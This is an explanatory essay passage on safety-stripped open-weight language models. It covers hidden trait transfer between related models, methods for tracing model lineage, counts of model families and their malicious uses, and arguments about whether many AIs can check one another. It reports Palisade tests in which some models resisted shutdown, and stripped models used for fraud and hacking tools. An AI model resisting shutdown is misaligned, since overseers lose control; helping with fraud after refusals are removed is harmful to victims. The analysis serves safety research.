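Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning, proposed that it depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Giving the teacher a preference shifts its parameters slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that started with the same parameters has to shift in a similar direction to imitate those numbers, so it picks up the preference too. In a student that started with different parameters, imitating the numbers should produce some other change. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting points, which suggested that a shared one was necessary.

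Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed in October that it isn't. They used 160-million-parameter Pythia models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table gives the typical increase over the controls in those runs.

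| What teacher and student shared | Runs showing transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In the last row, 5,010 runs showed transfer, while chance would rarely have produced more than about 586. The effect was usually tiny, but the largest was 61.1 points. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in architecture and were pretrained on different text. A shared origin makes transfer much stronger and more reliable, but transfer can occur without one.

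The medians leave out the runs without transfer, so they understate the advantage of a shared origin. The contrast was smaller among OLMo models, where the median fell from 9.6 points within the same model to 2.5 between models with different starting weights and pretraining text. All these models are small and had no post-training, so the exact figures may not apply to the assistants that people normally modify.

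Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then generated random sequences that matched them. In Pythia models, the random sequences caused 40 to 92 per cent as much transfer to students of the same model as the teacher's own sequences did. In OLMo, the figure was only 5 to 36 per cent.

This means traits can pass between derivatives of the same parent, as well as from parent to derivative. The maker of an uncensored fine-tune may use examples written by another derivative of the same parent, and the new model could pick up that derivative's preferences even if the maker has checked every example. Two derivatives trained on each other's text would probably grow more alike, and their makers might not notice. Abliteration does not transfer traits in this way.

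### Recognising a relative

Fine-tuning leaves enough of the original model in place for outsiders to identify related models, sometimes without the makers' cooperation. Some of the evidence comes from the random numbers that developers assign to a model's parameters before pretraining. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained models and found that they already strongly favoured certain next tokens. In one model, the favourite came up 58.5 times as often as it would by chance, and it changed when the researchers used different random numbers. Traces of these preferences survive training. They let the researchers distinguish two models trained identically from different random starts, even after extensive further training on a different kind of text.

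Deciding which of two relatives is the parent is harder, since similarity is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (2026) solves this by comparing their parameters with those of a third relative, the "witness". The changes that turned the true parent into the child and into the witness have little in common. The differences between the child and each of the other two models overlap more, because both include the child's own changes in reverse. The model from which the overlap is smaller is therefore the likely parent. Adding random noise to the child's parameters did not reduce the method's accuracy, but this isn't a demanding test, because the noise increases the overlap measured from the child and tends to make the decision easier.

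In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) inferred which models descend from which without access to their parameters, using the probability that each model assigns to chosen pieces of text. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's examples, and its descendants keep much of the increase. A child should therefore differ from its parent mainly on the last task it learned, and from a more distant ancestor on several tasks.

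In 25 small family trees, the method picked the correct parent 74 per cent of the time when the researchers had the original training examples. Random guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time in most of the trees. But Ogawa and colleagues assumed that they had every model in the family and a complete list of the training tasks, and they excluded models made by merging. The success rate would probably be lower on a public repository, where developers merge models and often don't describe their methods.

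A trace of descent also doesn't measure how much a derivative still behaves like its parent. A preference that shows up only in response to random text may have no effect on the answers people want. But Ogawa and colleagues point out that weaknesses found in a parent tend to carry over to its derivatives, so a trace of descent is useful in practice as a warning.

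## How many distinct systems there are, and who directs them

The number of safety-stripped models on Hugging Face is a poor guide to the number of independent systems, because derivatives inherit so much of their parent models' knowledge and errors. The 10a Labs survey contains enough detail for a rough estimate of how many independent systems there are.

### From repositories to families

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,360 relevant repositories, the pages where people publish their files. Only 3,471 of these held original safety-stripped models. The rest held compressed copies (8,164), merged models (547) or training data (178). Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies, and a single model that a commercial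 AI service commissioned reappeared in 73 other repositories.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reached a similar result using a different method. They mapped which models and datasets derive from which, then used known uncensored models to infer which others were uncensored. About 75 per cent of the 11,598 models they identified were compressed copies. Their definition covers any model without safeguards, so the total includes pretrained models that were never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is one of these.

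Many of the 3,471 originals share a parent, so the number of distinct systems is smaller still. By early 2026, a single automated program accounted for 54 per cent of new originals, so producers were increasingly making the same kind of edit to the same few model families.

One way to count families of unequal size is to calculate an effective number. If *s*ᵢ is the share of repositories that belong to family *i*, then

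effective number = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ².

The effective number is 4 when four families each have a quarter of the repositories, but 1.06 when one family has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each.

According to 10a Labs, 57 per cent of the repositories derive from Western models and 38 per cent from Chinese ones. It also gives the largest model families' shares within each group, so their overall shares can be calculated.

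| Family | Share within its group | Overall share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 80% of Chinese | 30.4% | 0.092 |
| Llama (Meta) | 52% of Western | 29.6% | 0.088 |
| Gemma (Google) | 17% of Western | 9.7% | 0.009 |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 15% of Western | 8.6% | 0.007 |

The squared shares add up to about 0.197, which gives an effective number of 5.1 families. This assumes that the remaining 22 per cent of repositories are split among many tiny families. If they all belonged to one family, the effective number would be 4.1.

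The estimate is also approximate because the shares within the Western group leave out models whose parent 10a Labs couldn't identify, and the overall shares count compressed copies, which gives extra weight to frequently copied families. There are more than five distinct parents, since a family such as Llama contains several models that Meta pretrained separately. But different families also share errors. If their errors were as correlated as those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in the forecasting study described earlier (0.77), five families would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

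The same calculation for the Western families alone gives about three. Chinese models made up 1 per cent of new repositories in early 2024 and 55 per cent by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. So the number of families grew because more companies pretrained and released models, while the people who strip refusals added thousands of repositories but no new families.

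Use may be even more concentrated than publication. Sokhansanj found that the 20 most popular providers of modified models accounted for nearly 86 per cent of downloads. However, downloads measure distribution rather than use, and one person can download a model many times.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a safety-stripped model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The rest included programs for coding and erotic role-play.

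An AI classifier labelled 25 per cent of the applications explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. It labelled the other 75 per cent ambiguous because they could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Nobody checked the labels by hand. A program that sorts someone's documents on a home computer may well be harmless, so the 75 per cent isn't evidence of bad intent.

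About 30 per cent of the applications run on Hartford's Dolphin models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because a popular download service offers Dolphin by default. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before automated editing multiplied the supply of stripped models. Application developers evidently use only a small part of the apparent variety of models.

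Names are a poor guide to how many distinct systems there are. The Dolphin name covers derivatives of several parents, including Llama and Mistral models. A model can also appear under more than one name. Lin and colleagues found that a role-play service with over 14,000 active users had renamed two Dolphin models to look like its own.

That service was one of 52 web applications in which they confirmed the use of uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic storytelling, and some offered more than one. The 32 relevant listings they found on underground forums covered much the same uses. Less is known about private users, because no company sees what people ask a model on their own computers. NPR reported anecdotes about people making pornography and about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to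 have researched explosives. It also quoted researchers who see legitimate uses in cybersecurity and in simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

The same model can serve very different purposes. 10a Labs describes two hacking tools that one developer built on a single Dolphin model, and concludes that the instructions, connected tools and interface made them malicious, without any further change to the model. But application makers usually choose a model that suits their purpose. In about 85 per cent of the malicious web services that Lin and colleagues examined, the model's advertised functions closely matched the service, and a few operators had trained their own models.

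### From the developer's decision to the user's

Two parties direct an intact open-weight model. The user decides what to ask for, and the developer has decided in advance that the model should refuse some requests, no matter who makes them. Removing refusals takes away most of the developer's part in directing the model.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a tool that automatically removes models' safety restrictions, wants control over models to be spread more widely. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. Sokhansanj warns that when control is spread out, no single provider can enforce a policy or monitor how people use the models. When Sokhansanj checked a large hosting service, only one of its 529 models was uncensored, so most people who use uncensored models probably run them privately.

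If users make the decisions, the conduct of stripped models will vary as much as their users do. The models themselves should become clearly more alike only if stripping removes nearly all refusals, since two models that fulfil every request have the same policy. Suppose that unrelated models refuse requests independently of each other. Two intact models that each comply with 19.2 per cent of harmful requests, the average in Sokhansanj's tests, will treat 69 per cent of the requests alike, mostly by refusing. Two stripped models that each comply with 80.0 per cent will treat 68 per cent alike, mostly by complying. If each complies with 95 per cent, they will treat about 90 per cent alike.

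One reply is that a system that helps people its parent would turn away is a different actor, whatever its internals. For example, a gang might use a stripped model to write letters that cheat a pensioner out of her savings, when the parent model would have refused to write them. It makes no difference to her that the two models share the same misconceptions about chemistry.

This is right about the consequences, but it attributes to the model a difference that comes partly from the user. If the gang and a hospice both download the same stripped model, there are two actors and one model, just as there would be if both had downloaded the intact parent to do their accounts. Stripping lets more people use a model for their own purposes, but those purposes still come from the users.

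Removing a model's refusals eliminates an influence that all the intact copies share, since the developer's refusals apply to every copy, however many people own one. Most people would welcome that influence when the refusals concern fraud. But if they concern criticism of a government, as with DeepSeek-R1, one company can restrict what every owner learns from the model. Owners of copies without the refusals are more independent of the developer in that respect, though they still depend on the same parent model for facts.

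### Whether copies are separate parties

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways of telling AI systems apart for legal purposes. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible person. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. By the thin standard, the gang and the hospice have separate systems, even if their files are identical.

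The thick standard is harder to apply, because an agent's boundaries need not match those of a model. Suppose an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to repair a home network. If their goal is only that the network gets repaired, any copy's success will satisfy them all, and they may act as one party. If each copy's goal is to be the one that repairs it, they are rivals despite having the same parameters. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which some models resisted shutdown more strongly when told that no other copy of them existed. This suggests that at least some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own.

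Derivatives also raise the question of how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replace every plank, and leave the question open. But their emphasis on goals suggests that an abliterated model that has lost little besides its refusals is less clearly a new agent than a copy that further training has made broadly malicious.

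They propose to avoid the philosophical problem by creating "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AIs would run. A corporation's actions would have legal force only if they carried its digital certificate, so the law could always trace them to an owner. Because the AIs in charge would control valuable resources, they would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Over time, the corporations should become stable units that respond to legal penalties. This could work for AIs that need to sign contracts or hold money, but it would do much less about a stripped model on a laptop, whose owner can use its answers without mentioning that an AI was involved.

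*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* gives a reason to count copies as one party. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land risks a rebellion, but an AI could send a copy of its own mind and stay in constant contact with it. Copies might therefore cooperate far more closely than people do. But Millidge also expects some copies to start pursuing their own reproduction, as cancer cells do in a body. These arguments concern future AIs with lasting goals of their own, so they apply only loosely to a stripped chatbot that answers one user's questions.

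### Many AIs that check one another

The number of separate parties matters to people who hope that many AIs will keep one another in check. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that rule by a single power has historically coincided with totalitarianism, and that institutions with several centres of power have been more resilient. Millidge expects that if one AI threatened all the others, they would have strong incentives to unite against it.

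In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that the probability of every AI becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of AIs grows. They assume that the AIs are independent and have unrelated objectives. If each of *n* AIs becomes harmful with probability *p*, the probability that they all do is *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 10 per cent, the probability for five AIs is one in 100,000.

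Common descent undermines that assumption. Suppose that a flaw in a shared parent makes all its derivatives harmful with probability *c*, and that otherwise they fail independently. The probability that they all become harmful is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

If *c* is 5 per cent, the result never falls below 5 per cent, however many derivatives there are.

*The Polarity Problem* uses a thought experiment in which each new artificial general intelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning it has the goals people want it to have. If the chances are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five systems is aligned, and at least one of 3,471 almost certainly is. But if the 3,471 are derivatives of five parents, and fine-tuning never changes whether a system is aligned, the chance is still 41 per cent. Fine-tuning can change a model's values, so the chance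 for a real population would fall between these extremes.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having several models debate questions such as how to stop the exploitation of nature. They gave the models different priorities through prompts, then had a person or another model try to change their positions. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that commercial models were hard to push towards harmful positions, but for the same reason would be hard to correct if they already held one. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient.

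The experiment shows that models can argue for different positions, but prompts can produce different positions without making the underlying errors independent. Being easy to influence is also a doubtful advantage, because a model that others can talk out of a harmful position may be just as easy to talk into one. A safety-stripped model is an extreme case, since it will help one person defend a computer network and help another attack it. It will usually restrain another AI only if a user wants it to. In the whistleblowing tests, two of the four stripped models contacted outsiders about wrongdoing far less often than their parent models did.

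There is also a more basic objection to relying on the number of AIs. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals won't protect people unless some of those AIs care about people. If one in ten did, they might be able to negotiate a share of the future for humanity, but the page argues that developers are nowhere near achieving even that. This objection is strong against a forecast about AIs that pursue their own goals. It is weaker where people direct the AIs, since many of those people do care about others.

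What the AIs are supposed to prevent determines which of the five kinds of difference the forecast needs. Stopping one company or government from dominating requires AIs that serve conflicting purposes and have roughly equal abilities. Stripped models can serve conflicting purposes because their users have conflicting purposes. But their limited abilities are a problem, since 41 per cent of the repositories in the 10a Labs catalogue hold models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. NPR reported in May 2026 that even the best open-weight models were up to a year behind the leading closed ones.

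Protecting against AIs with harmful goals of their own requires models whose dispositions don't all fail together. Further training can change a model's dispositions substantially. Abliteration usually changes them much less, and it can weaken the ones that lead a model to object.

AIs can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out about teams of AI agents. Having users with different purposes doesn't help. A landlord and a tenant may use two stripped copies of the same Qwen model to argue opposite sides of a dispute, but if the model misinterprets a clause in the tenancy law, neither copy is likely to catch the error.
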